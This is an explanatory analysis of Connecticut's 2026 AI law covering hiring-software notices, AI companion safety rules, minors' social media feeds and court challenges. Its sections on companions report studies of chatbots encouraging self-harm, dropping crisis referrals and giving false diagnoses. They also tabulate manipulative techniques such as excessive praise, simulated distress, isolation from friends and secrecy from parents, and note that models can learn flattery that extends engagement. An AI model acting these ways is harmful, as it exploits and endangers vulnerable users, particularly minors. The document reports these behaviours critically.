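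For promotions and dismissals, the notice goes to employees. If the hospital had to cut three of its 40 billing clerks and used software to rank them, it should notify all 40 before choosing, for the same reason it should notify all 300 applicants.

### What the vendor must tell the hospital

The hospital can't explain how the software assesses a CV unless the vendor explains it first. Section 8 therefore requires the developer to give the deployer all the information the deployer needs for its notices. This duty covers only tools that were advertised, configured, contracted for, sold or licensed to materially influence employment decisions.

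If the recruiter instead pastes all 300 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best 20, the hospital still has to send the notice. But the chatbot's maker probably doesn't have to give the hospital any information, because it did not sell the chatbot for this purpose. The hospital would then have to describe how the chatbot assesses personal data without really knowing. A product built for hiring would be easier to use lawfully, though not necessarily fairer.

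The vendor may take over the hospital's duties under sections 9 and 10 through a binding contract that clearly states which duties it has assumed. The wording suggests that those duties then pass to the vendor, so the Attorney General would have to pursue the vendor if the 300 notices never went out. The contract does not affect the hospital's responsibility for discrimination, which comes from a different law.

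Neither the vendor nor the hospital has to disclose trade secrets or other information that the law protects. Anyone who withholds information for this reason must notify "the person from whom such information is being withheld" and state the basis for withholding it. If the vendor refuses to explain its scoring method, it must notify the hospital. It is less clear whether anyone has to tell the applicants, because the hospital cannot withhold something it doesn't know. The April draft avoided this problem by requiring a notice to the employee or applicant. The hospital would be safest saying in its own notice that the vendor has withheld the scoring method.

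A breach of any of these notice and information rules is an unfair trade practice that only the Attorney General can pursue. Violators may get 60 days to correct breaches that occur before 2028.

### No risk assessments or governance programmes

The act requires employers to make disclosures, but not to implement governance programs or risk assessments, as Marmor and colleagues recognised. Faegre Drinker, however, tells businesses that they "must implement governance programs, risk assessments, and clear disclosures".

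The same alert makes a more dangerous mistake by describing two legal protections that are not in sections 7 to 14. The first is a presumption that a business used reasonable care if it complied with the act. The second is a defence for businesses that find a violation through testing, fix it within 60 days and follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk. Both resemble parts of broader bills on high-risk AI that Connecticut considered and did not pass. An unnecessary risk assessment costs the hospital some money but may still be useful, whereas relying on a protection that doesn't exist could cause it to lose a discrimination case that it should have settled.

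Connecticut lawmakers also considered a much stricter bill than SB 5. Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 435* (2026) describes the proposal, which the labour committee approved 9-4 in March 2026. Employers would have needed an independent bias audit before using a tool and every year afterwards, from an auditor approved by the labour commissioner. A trained person with the power to overrule the software would have had to review every decision. LegiPlex's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections For Employees* (2026) lists no steps for the bill after April 17, four days before the Senate passed SB 5.

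### Colorado and other jurisdictions

Colorado is the closest comparison because it recently replaced a broad AI law with a narrower one. Its 2024 law would have required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*, the replacement that Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026 omits all three. The new law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, covers housing, lending, education and several other fields as well as employment.

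Colorado still gives rejected applicants many more rights than Connecticut does. A Colorado employer must describe the tool's role within 30 days of an adverse decision (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The applicant can ask for the personal data the tool used, correct factual errors, and request a meaningful human review.

| | Connecticut's act | Connecticut's SB 435 (not passed) | Colorado's new law |
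|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the tool's use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after a rejection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Right to correct data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | No | Yes, of every decision | On request, after a rejection |
| Independent bias audit | No | Every year | No |
| Private lawsuits over these rules | No | Yes | No |

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) show how detailed the explanation could be. An employer would have to state the main reasons for the rejection, and citing "internal standards or policies" would be too vague. If a score was one of the reasons, the employer would have to disclose it. If the software had inferred something about the applicant, such as social class from an address and past jobs, the employer would have to identify the inference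 and the data behind it. Under these rules the woman who came 140th could learn her score and discover, for example, that the software had missed four years of her billing experience. In Connecticut she would get only a notice before the decision.

New York City's Local Law 144, unlike Colorado's law, relies on audits. Before using a tool, an employer must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The law covers hiring and promotion but not dismissal. Illinois has amended its human rights law to prohibit employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and requires them to give notice when they use it in employment decisions. California's privacy regulations go further than Connecticut's act by requiring risk assessments from the larger businesses they cover.

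### Notice alone or audits

The best argument for Connecticut's approach is its low cost. The hospital can write one notice and use it for every vacancy until it changes its software. In *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026), CBIA complained of "costly new compliance obligations" for employers that use AI in hiring, but that objection applies much more to SB 435 than to a six-item notice. The notice also gives rejected applicants a reason to ask questions, which they lack today.

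It is much less likely to reveal discrimination. An applicant sees her own rejection, not the other 299 results. Even the hospital may not notice a moderate bias in a single vacancy. Suppose the software tends to produce a top 20 with eight women and 12 men when equal numbers have applied. A fair ranking would put eight or fewer women in the top 20 about a quarter of the time, so one such result would not show bias. Over 50 similar vacancies, though, the software would have picked about 400 women and 600 men, which would almost never happen by chance. Someone has to collect the results to see this pattern, and the act does not require it.

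The notice duty will also be hard to enforce. When an employer sends no notice, the Attorney General can't tell from the outside whether it has no such software, believes that its software does not meaningfully alter the outcome, or is breaking the law. The unticked boxes on New York's layoff notices are a discouraging sign for a rule that relies on employers to judge what their own software did.

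Audits have problems too. A small employer may hire too few people to produce meaningful figures, and an audit based on other firms' applicants may miss a bias that comes from the employer's own job descriptions. Bias involving traits such as disability is hard to test for because many applicants do not disclose them. SB 435 would have barred an employer from using a tool if the latest audit found "any disparate impact", unless the employer had made corrections that the labour commissioner approved. The bill left the meaning of disparate impact to later regulations. If the term had covered every measurable difference between groups, even fair tools would often have failed by chance.

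Requiring vendors to test each major version of their software and give the results to every employer that buys it would avoid some of these problems. Vendors can combine data from many employers, and the cost per employer would be low. From October 2027, Connecticut will require vendors to give employers only the six items they need for their notices, which do not include test results.

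## AI companions and the rules for users under 18

From January 1, 2027, companies that offer AI companions in Connecticut must have a protocol for users who express a risk of suicide, self-harm or violence, and must take steps to stop their products from claiming to be human. If a user is or seems to be under 18, companies must also guard against romantic or sexual conversation and a list of manipulative techniques. Section 4 of the act defines the terms, section 5 covers all users and section 6 covers minors.

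### What counts as an AI companion

An AI companion is any AI with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". This tests what the product can do, not what its maker intended. The Connecticut General Assembly then excluded several kinds of product:

- chatbots that people use only for purposes such as customer service, business operations, patient care, education or financial services, if the company does not market them as companions;
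- video game chatbots that keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to create emotional attachment;
- narrow teaching tools that follow a curriculum and do not offer open-ended companionship;
- health care systems that support treatment, have no human-like features and do not aim to meet emotional needs;
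- narrow tools for a single topic or function, unless their main function is to discuss mental health.

The definition also excludes a firm that supplies a model to someone else, to the extent that the firm does not alone decide how the model reaches end users. If a start-up builds a companion app on a large company's model, the duties normally fall on the start-up.

A general assistant with memory is probably a companion under the act. Suppose one helps a student revise chemistry on Monday and asks on Friday how the test went. Its replies are human-like, and it can continue from one conversation to the next. It is not a narrow tool, and the student doesn't use it only for education. Its maker could argue that remembering facts is not a "relationship", a term the act does not define, but that argument would be much stronger if the memory were switched off.

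Many children use the same chatbots for homework and for company. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

The definition excludes bots that customers use "only" for customer service, so it doesn't cover an airline's refund bot, even one that is friendly and remembers the customer's last trip. The exclusion might no longer apply if the airline let the bot chat about anything.

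A blacksmith in a fantasy game is also exempt if he can talk only about swords and quests. The game exception no longer applies if he will discuss the player's divorce. The exception also requires that the character be unable to discuss self-harm, so a developer who makes the blacksmith respond kindly to a suicidal player and offer a crisis number might lose it. A fixed message from the game itself would be safer.

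### The crisis protocol and the second referral

Each companion must use "evidence-based methods" to detect when a user clearly indicates a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence. It must have measures to prevent replies that encourage any of these, and must refer the user to mental health resources, including the 988 suicide prevention line. The operator must post this protocol prominently on its website. The operator does not have to alert a parent or the emergency services.

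Chatbots usually recommend outside help when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but many stop once the user declines it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, held in September 2026. Each began with a statement of suicidal thoughts, and in 99.7% of them the first reply recommended outside help. The scripted user then declined that help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five comparisons between consecutive versions of a model, the newer version stopped sooner. The study tested the models without the safety instructions that consumer apps may add, so the apps could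 do better.

The act requires a second referral when a user again clearly expresses a risk, but not when the user declines help, so it would not close this gap. One of the scripted refusals, "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", expresses no new risk, so a chatbot that dropped the subject at that point would comply with the act.

If the user expresses a risk again, the companion must refer them to "mental health services" in line with clinical best practices. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the act defines neither this standard nor "evidence-based methods". Repeating a phone number may not be enough. People who train to help others in a suicidal crisis learn to ask what is stopping the person from getting help, but in the study, only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked this.

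The second referral also contains a drafting mistake. The act defines a mental health service as one "provided by an operator", meaning the company that provides the companion. Read literally, the act would require the companion to refer a suicidal user to that company's own services. Lawmakers cannot have meant this, and a court would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

The word "clearly" limits the protocol more seriously, because the act demands most in response to direct statements about suicide, which chatbots already handle best. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 research review, reports that chatbots have become much better at responding to such statements but are still poor at recognising hints. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, using scenarios from clinicians. The chatbots failed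 to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases. The failure rate per conversation was lower, because a chatbot was counted as failing a scenario if it failed in any version of it.

### When users must be told they are talking to an AI

An operator has to give notice only if a reasonable user would take the companion for a human. An app that displays "AI friend" on every screen may not need a notice. If notice is required, the operator can either keep a written notice visible throughout the conversation or give written or spoken notices at intervals. Notices given at intervals must start at the beginning of the first interaction in any 24-hour period and, while the conversation is continuous, repeat at least every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

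A 15-year-old who talks to an AI companion from 8 pm to 10:30 pm should get three notices, at 8, 9 and 10 pm. An adult who talks to one from noon to 7 pm should also get three, at noon, 3 pm and 6 pm. An operator might argue that two are enough for the adult, because the noon notice also covers the first three-hour period and the unfinished last period needs none, but giving three is safer.

The act does not define "continuous". If the girl chats for 50 minutes, stops for dinner and chats for another 50, she may get only one notice. A permanent label avoids this ambiguity and is probably simpler to run.

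Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human or contradicting a notice. The rule has no exception for fiction, so if an adult asks a companion to play a human detective, the character's claim to be human could technically be a problem. A court might well find the operator's measures reasonable, though.

### The extra rules for minors

Before providing a companion to a minor, the operator must have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the companion from engaging in any romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction with the minor. The measures must also prevent it from encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, disordered eating, or illegal drinking or drug use, and from discouraging the minor from seeking help from a professional or an appropriate adult.

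The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) summarises this as a ban on companions that are "capable of" such behaviour. The act is less strict, because it requires good preventive measures rather than a product that never fails. It also doesn't identify the industry standards, so the standard could be low if most companies' measures are weak.

Mock and colleagues repeated their tests with an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was aged 13 to 17 and that it should avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence. They based the instruction on principles that OpenAI had published for users under 18. Failures on romantic and sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%, and failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. An operator that had not taken even this simple step would struggle to claim that it met industry standards.

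The act also lists eight manipulative techniques. The examples below are invented.

| Technique | Example with a 15-year-old |
|---|---|
| Prompting her to use the companion for emotional support or company | A late-night notification asking if she wants to talk about her day |
| Praising her excessively | Calling every poem she writes a masterpiece |
| Mimicking a romantic relationship | Calling her its girlfriend |
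| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when she wants to leave | Claiming that it will cry if she logs off |
| Isolating her or fostering inappropriate emotional dependence | Telling her that her friends will never understand her |
| Encouraging her to withhold information from parents or trusted adults | Suggesting that she keep a problem at school secret |
| Discouraging breaks or suggesting frequent returns | Asking her to check in every few hours |
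| Asking for money to maintain the relationship | Telling her the friendship will end unless she upgrades |

Each technique counts only if it is "intended to extend interaction". Intent could be hard to prove, because a model can learn to flatter users if flattered users stay longer, even when no one at the company planned it. The act also bars operators from optimising engagement in a way that disregards the other rules for minors, which may help in such cases. The separate ban on romantic interaction has no intent requirement. Under that ban, an AI companion cannot play a 17-year-old's love interest, though it can probably help her edit a love story.

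A companion may offer mental health services to a minor only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is designed to deliver them.
- Its developers follow clinical best practices and have made clear who is accountable for harm.
- The minor and any treating professional can easily find its functions, limits and privacy policies.
- It states at the start of each interaction that it is not a licensed professional.
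- The company does not market it as a substitute for one.

General assistants will usually fail the first condition, so their makers must stop them from offering such services. This may be the hardest rule to meet. Even with the teen instruction, the chatbots that Mock and colleagues tested wrongly gave mental health diagnoses in 60% of the relevant cases. They did so more often when the teenager kept pressing.

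Operators must also give minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings. The act does not specify whose choice prevails when they disagree, so an operator arguably complies even if a child can undo a one-hour limit set by a parent.

### How an operator knows a user's age

The rules for minors protect anyone the operator "knows, or has reason to believe" is under 18. If a user mentions her tenth-grade homework, the operator has reason to believe she is under 18. The act doesn't expressly require operators of AI companions to check users' ages, though it will require social media platforms to determine them from 2028.

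Without age checks, many companies may know little about how old their users are. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, a study of 25 chatbots, found age verification at only five of 15 companion platforms. According to NPR, most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13, but a Common Sense Media survey found that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion.

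Operators also have a defence to the conduct rules if, before providing the companion, they knew or had reason to believe that the user was an adult. The defence does not cover the duty to offer screen-time tools. It is unclear how the defence applies when evidence of the user's age conflicts. For example, a girl might tick a box in January confirming that she is 18, then mention her tenth-grade class in March. The operator could argue that the January tick protects it indefinitely. A court could instead treat each new session as providing the companion again, so that the March remark counts from then on. This reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since otherwise a single false tick would remove most of a child's protection.

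### Evidence on use and harm

About a third of young people seem to use AI for company. A 2025 Common Sense Media survey found that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried an AI companion, but only 33% had used one for social interaction or relationships, according to Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries also found that 33% used AI for companionship.

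*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review, describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. These reports depend on what the teenagers remembered and how they understood it. But even if most of them were mistaken, the rest would be a good reason for the ban on encouraging self-harm.

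It is much less certain that companions make young people lonelier or more depressed. Gallup found more loneliness among those who used AI as a friend, and the JED Foundation found worse mental health among students who turned to AI in distress, but neither survey can show whether the AI use or the poor mental health came first. The research review describes a long-term study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, so the link probably exists at least partly because poor mental health leads to heavy use.

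Apps built as companions performed worse than most general assistants in simulated crises. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 conversations through public interfaces, with personas that included teenagers and adults. Replika and Character.AI averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, against 5.0 for general assistants. Experts checked the scoring definitions, but an AI model did the scoring, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. The general assistants varied widely, with GPT-5.5 averaging 2.1 and Grok 4.3 averaging 12.0. A law that covered only products sold as companions would not cover Grok, which is a point in favour of Connecticut's broad definition.

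### California, New York and other states

California's SB 243 has required companion chatbots to refer users with suicidal thoughts to crisis services since January 2026, as Nepal and colleagues note. The original 2025 version also requires reminders to take a break every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. Connecticut requires more frequent notices, and its "reason to believe" standard covers more children, but its notices do not have to suggest a break. California also lets injured users sue, while in Connecticut only the Attorney General can enforce these rules. However, section 6 omits section 5's sentence expressly ruling out private lawsuits.

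New York's original 2025 law requires a crisis protocol and a reminder every three hours, but has no separate rules for minors. The 15-year-old in the earlier example would get one notice during her evening in New York, compared with three in Connecticut.

Several newer laws are closer to Connecticut's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Washington and Georgia use the same one-hour and three-hour intervals, Oregon has a similar test for whether an operator knows a user's age, and Idaho, Nebraska and Georgia require similar tools for parents. An operator that serves the whole country will probably apply the strictest version of each rule everywhere.

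### Free speech and access to support

Companies might challenge the notices as compelled speech. NetChoice, a trade group for online companies, has sued on those grounds over New York's mental health warnings on social media (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court has blocked a similar law in Colorado. But a notice that users are talking to an AI states a plain fact, so it is easier to defend than a health warning whose science the companies dispute.

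The limits on what a companion may write to minors are more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Whether praise is "excessive" depends on its content, and courts are usually suspicious of laws that regulate speech by its content. They would first have to decide how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's output. But courts do not always side with the companies. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media, though its decision is not binding in Connecticut. Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis's technology blog, attacked the ruling as moral panic.

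The objection about access to support is harder to answer. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. About 19% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 92% found it at least somewhat helpful, and most had told nobody, so some may have had no other support. But users may find advice helpful without getting better. Research by Surgo Health and the JED Foundation found that short-term relief was common but often did not last, and that neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI replaced other care.

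Section 6 lets a minor talk to a chatbot about a bad day, but its definition of mental health services includes "counseling" and "crisis intervention". A cautious company could read those terms to cover any serious conversation about suicide, and might have its chatbot give minors the 988 number and end the conversation. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, 73% of first replies included a question about the user's safety, and the clinicians who worked with Mock and colleagues also wanted chatbots to ask follow-up questions. The Attorney General could reduce the risk of chatbots ending these conversations early by confirming that asking whether a child is safe does not count as offering a mental health service.

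## Personalised social media feeds for minors from January 2028

From January 1, 2028, social media platforms may not show Connecticut users under 18 a feed based on their personal data unless a parent consents. Section 39 of the act also sets a one-hour limit on minors' use of such feeds, requires a mental health warning, and makes platforms publish yearly figures. The section closely follows Governor Lamont's House Bill 5037. The Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of that bill describes the same one-hour limit and start date. The late start gives platforms time to prepare, according to the local broadcaster News 12.

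### Which platforms and feeds count

A covered platform is any site or app that, as a significant part of its service, recommends or ranks text, images or video that its users post or share. The definition excludes platforms that mainly sell goods and those that schools use solely for education under a contract. It also leaves out audio, so it seems not to cover an app for sharing only voice recordings.

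The act sets no minimum size for platforms. Davis Polk points out that New York's rules exempt most platforms with fewer than 5 million monthly users or fewer than 20,000 monthly users who are minors. A Connecticut hiking forum with 3,000 members would be covered if it ranked posts by what each member had clicked on before.

The main rule concerns feeds based on information about the user or the user's device. A platform may show one if it has determined that the user is an adult or has a parent's consent. It needs neither if:

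- the information is not persistently linked to the user or device and does not concern the user's past activity on other people's posts;
- the feed depends only on privacy or accessibility settings, or on technical details of the device;
- the user asked for the item, or follows the account, page or group it comes from;
- the item answers a search, is a private message, or comes next in a series by the same creator;
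- the platform needs the information to comply with the rest of section 39.

A 15-year-old can therefore still watch videos from accounts she follows, search for others, or see a list of the day's most popular posts. She cannot get a personalised feed without a parent's consent. The platform may not charge her more or give her a worse service because of this rule, unless compliance requires it.

### How a platform determines age

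Platforms must use "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" to determine a user's age, but the act does not define these methods. The rule affects adults too, because a platform must try to determine their age before showing them a personalised feed. If reasonable methods do not determine a user's age, the platform must presume that the user is an adult. It must treat the user as a minor if it later gains actual knowledge that they are one.

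If age-estimation software estimates from a 15-year-old's face that she is between 14 and 20, the platform may presume that she is an adult and show her a personalised feed without asking a parent. But the presumption applies only to the feed rule. The platform must still show her the mental health warning, because only users it has "reasonably determined" to be adults are exempt.

The default settings are harder to apply because they protect anyone under 18, whatever the platform knows about the user's age. Read literally, the act lets the platform treat this girl as an adult and show her the feed, but requires it to stop the feed after an hour because she is a minor. A court might well avoid this result by extending the presumption to the default settings. A cautious platform would apply the defaults to everyone whose age it could not determine, but many adults would then have to prove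 their age to remove them.

Platforms may use information collected to check age or obtain a parent's consent only for that purpose. They must delete it immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires them to keep it. They can presumably keep the result, such as "over 18", since otherwise they would have to check at every visit. Immediate deletion protects privacy but leaves platforms with less evidence if the Attorney General later asks whether their checks were reasonable.

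### The default settings for minors

Section 39 requires four defaults for users under 18:

- at most one hour a day of personalised feed;
- notifications about personalised recommendations only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. Eastern time;
- no messages from people she is not connected to, who also cannot see or respond to her posts;
- no "sensitive content".

A platform that knows a user is a minor cannot show them a personalised feed without a parent's consent, so the one-hour limit matters only once a parent has consented. The parent can then change the daily limit and the hours for notifications, but does not get general access to the child's account.

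The act's limit on notifications to minors after 9 p.m. covers only those related to personalised recommendations, so a friend's message can still arrive at 11 p.m. News 12 describes the rule more broadly, reporting that children will no longer receive notifications after 9 p.m., and Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General to Big Tech* describes it in much the same way.

The rule on sensitive content may achieve little, because the act defines such content as whatever the platform considers a breach of its own community standards. A platform would normally remove most of that anyway.

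The contact rule lets a parent require the restricted mode, which is already the default, but does not expressly let a parent relax it. Under a strict reading, a 17-year-old musician could not have a public account even with her parents' permission. The term "default setting" suggests that someone can change the mode, and Greenwich Free Press assumes that parents can, but lawmakers should have said so in the act.

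### An example: five hours on a Saturday

The warning, which cites the US Surgeon General, states that social media may benefit some young people but is linked to significant mental health harms and "has not been proven safe for young users". It must appear in black letters on a white background with a black border.

Suppose a 15-year-old girl's mother has consented to a personalised feed and raised the daily limit from one hour to three. On a Saturday in February 2028, the girl uses the platform from 10 a.m. to noon, from 3 p.m. to 5:30 p.m. and from 8:30 p.m. to 9 p.m. She spends the first half hour on messages, then watches the personalised feed until she reaches the limit.

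| Time | Total use so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | None | A warning covers at least 75% of the screen for at least 30 seconds, and she cannot close it |
| 4 p.m. | 3 hours | A warning covers at least 25% of the screen for at least 10 seconds, unless she closes it |
| 4:30 p.m. | 3.5 hours | She reaches her three-hour feed limit, but can still search, send messages and watch accounts she follows |
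| 5 p.m. | 4 hours | Another 25% warning |
| 9 p.m. | 5 hours | Another 25% warning; notifications about recommended posts stop until 8 a.m. |

She gets four warnings, which together take about a minute if she closes none of them and the platform uses the minimum times. Her mother's decision doesn't change that number, because the warnings depend on all use of the platform, not just the feed. Each platform counts separately, so if the girl spent two and a half hours on each of two apps, she would see only two warnings, one when she first opened each app.

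A time limit alone may not change much. Internal TikTok documents reported by NPR in 2024 showed that a default 60-minute limit cut teenagers' average use only from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. Teenagers could get past that limit by entering a passcode, whereas getting past Connecticut's requires a parent, so it should reduce use of the feed more. The effect on total use could still be small, because minors can stay on the platform after the feed stops. The later warnings are easy to close, but the first may deter them more, if only because waiting 30 seconds is annoying.

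### The yearly public figures

By March 1 each year, starting in 2028, platforms must publish four figures for the previous calendar year:

- the number of people in Connecticut who used the platform;
- the share of them for whom a parent consented to a personalised feed;
- the shares with and without the default settings switched on;
- average daily use, broken down by age and hour of the day.

The second figure will be hard to interpret because it is a share of all users, not of minors. Suppose a platform has a million users in Connecticut, including 100,000 minors, and parents have consented for 40,000 of them. It would report 4%, and readers could not tell that this was 40% of the minors. The Attorney General, who decides the form of the reports, could fix this by asking for the number of minors.

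The figures on daily use are more promising. The first report covers 2027, before the other rules apply, so it could provide a baseline for measuring whether teenagers' use falls afterwards. But platforms that have not yet checked users' ages may have poor data for that year.

### Lawsuits over similar rules

Nobody appears to have sued over section 39 by early December 2026, but it may be too early. The trade group NetChoice did not sue New York and Vermont over their rules for minors until November (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). Vermont's law starts in January 2027, and New York's limits on feeds and overnight alerts are due on January 25, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules before January* (2026). If a suit against Connecticut came similarly close to the January 2028 start date, it would be filed in late 2027.

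The New York and Vermont cases could matter most for Connecticut, because the same federal appeals court covers all three states and its rulings bind Connecticut's federal courts. The most closely related rulings so far come from outside that circuit.

| Section 39 rule | Closest law | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's consent for feeds; one-hour default | California's SB 976 | Judge refused to block it, August 2026; companies have appealed |
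| Restricted contact | California's SB 976 | Appeals court let it stand, September 2025 |
| Notification hours; yearly figures | California's SB 976 | Judge blocked both, 2024 |
| Age checks | California's design code for children | Appeals court found no likely violation on the evidence so far, March 2026 |
| Age checks and parental consent | Nebraska's social media law | Judge blocked both, June 2026 |
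| Warning label | Minnesota's label law | On hold in July 2026 |

### Whether a personalised feed is speech

SB 976 is very similar to section 39. It requires a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor a personalised feed, and sets a default limit of one hour a day. Meta, TikTok and Google asked a federal court to block these rules under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the US Supreme Court in 2024 treated a platform's content moderation as protected expression, much like a newspaper editor's choices. They argued that a feed also carries a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". They added that their engineers decide what the software should aim for, and that nobody can separate the ranking from the moderation.

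Judge Edward Davila disagreed in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He reasoned that a platform expresses a view when it bans hate speech, but not when it shows a teenager cat videos because its software predicts she will watch them. He called such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The law still let platforms remove whatever they disliked and let minors search for whatever they wanted. All of this applies equally to section 39.

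At a hearing in June, California cited a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video reached her feed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Her case is a good argument for regulating feeds, but it does not help decide whether a feed is speech.

Clay Calvert, in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026), criticises the order for making it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently. He has a point, because YouTube's users upload hundreds of hours of video every minute and a search helps only someone who already knows what to look for. The mirror comparison also has limits. A platform chooses how much weight to give likes, comments and finished videos, so two platforms could show the same girl quite different feeds. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are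 protected, so the appeal is hard to predict.

Davila noted that more evidence could change the result. Later in August he refused to suspend the rules during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would cause irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In October, California told the appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, that the feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" and harm children in many ways, as MediaPost reports in *California To Court* (2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

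In an earlier SB 976 case, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected NetChoice's bid to block the feed rules for every platform at once. Some feeds may express a platform's own message while others only reflect users' preferences, so each company had to bring its own evidence. The court also let California make minors' accounts private by default, because that rule passed intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test that courts apply to some limits on speech, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025). Connecticut's contact rule therefore looks fairly safe.

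The notification limits and the requirement to publish yearly figures are more vulnerable, since Davila blocked California's versions of both in 2024. Connecticut could argue that its notification rule covers only personalised recommendations, which he now considers unexpressive. That argument would not help with the yearly figures, because that requirement forces platforms to publish information.

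Platforms may also raise Section 230, the federal law that shields them from much liability for what their users post. Meta, TikTok and Google have used both Section 230 and the First Amendment against a newer California law that bars platforms from giving under-16s features such as personalised feeds, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*.

### Age checks and parental consent in court

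Courts disagree more about age checks. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit found that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to defeat the age-estimation rule in California's design code (Bloomberg Government, *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed*, 2026). Three months later a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age-verification and parental-consent rules, finding that they probably violated the rights of both users and companies, but he let stand a dashboard for parents (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). The appeals court that ruled on Ohio's restrictions in June, however, upheld them.

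NetChoice objects that Vermont's law does not clearly define the age checks it requires and would push websites to collect sensitive data from everyone, as Sugue (2026) reports in *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*. NetChoice could make both complaints about section 39, but Connecticut would have decent answers, because platforms must delete the data and may presume that a user is an adult when a reasonable check fails. Section 39 is also easier to defend than a law that requires a parent's consent to open an account, which it does not.

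### The warning label in court

NetChoice argues that Minnesota's warning label forces websites to repeat the state's view on a "highly controversial topic", the effect of social media on mental health (MediaPost, *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law*, 2026). Minnesota's Attorney General, Keith Ellison, replied in August that there is "little risk that the Act will chill speech" (MediaPost, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*, 2026). The law was on hold on July 1 while the case continued (Hoggard, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*, 2026), and the court does not seem to have ruled on NetChoice's request since then.

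Ellison's reply does not fully answer the objection, because a label can leave websites free to publish whatever they like and still make them deliver a message they dispute. Connecticut could argue that its label states a plain fact, since it only reports what the Surgeon General has said. But platforms that dispute the warning would still have to repeat it, and a court has already blocked Colorado's similar law.

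The size of Connecticut's label adds to the risk. NetChoice also argues that New York's label blocks protected speech by making people view warnings, as Mion (2026) reports in *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*. Connecticut's first warning strengthens that argument because it fills three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds and users cannot close it. The state could reduce the risk by letting users dismiss it, as they can with the later warnings.

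## State agencies' own use of AI and the programmes the act creates

Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut state agencies that buy an AI system have had to publish an impact assessment of it at least 60 days before they start using it. Under section 38 of the act, they also may not use AI to deliver public assistance, or in any function that will materially affect people's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare, unless they follow the state's standards. Section 37 expands the yearly public list of the AI systems that agencies use. Other sections create a pilot programme in which private organisations check AI models, an online academy and a working group on future laws.

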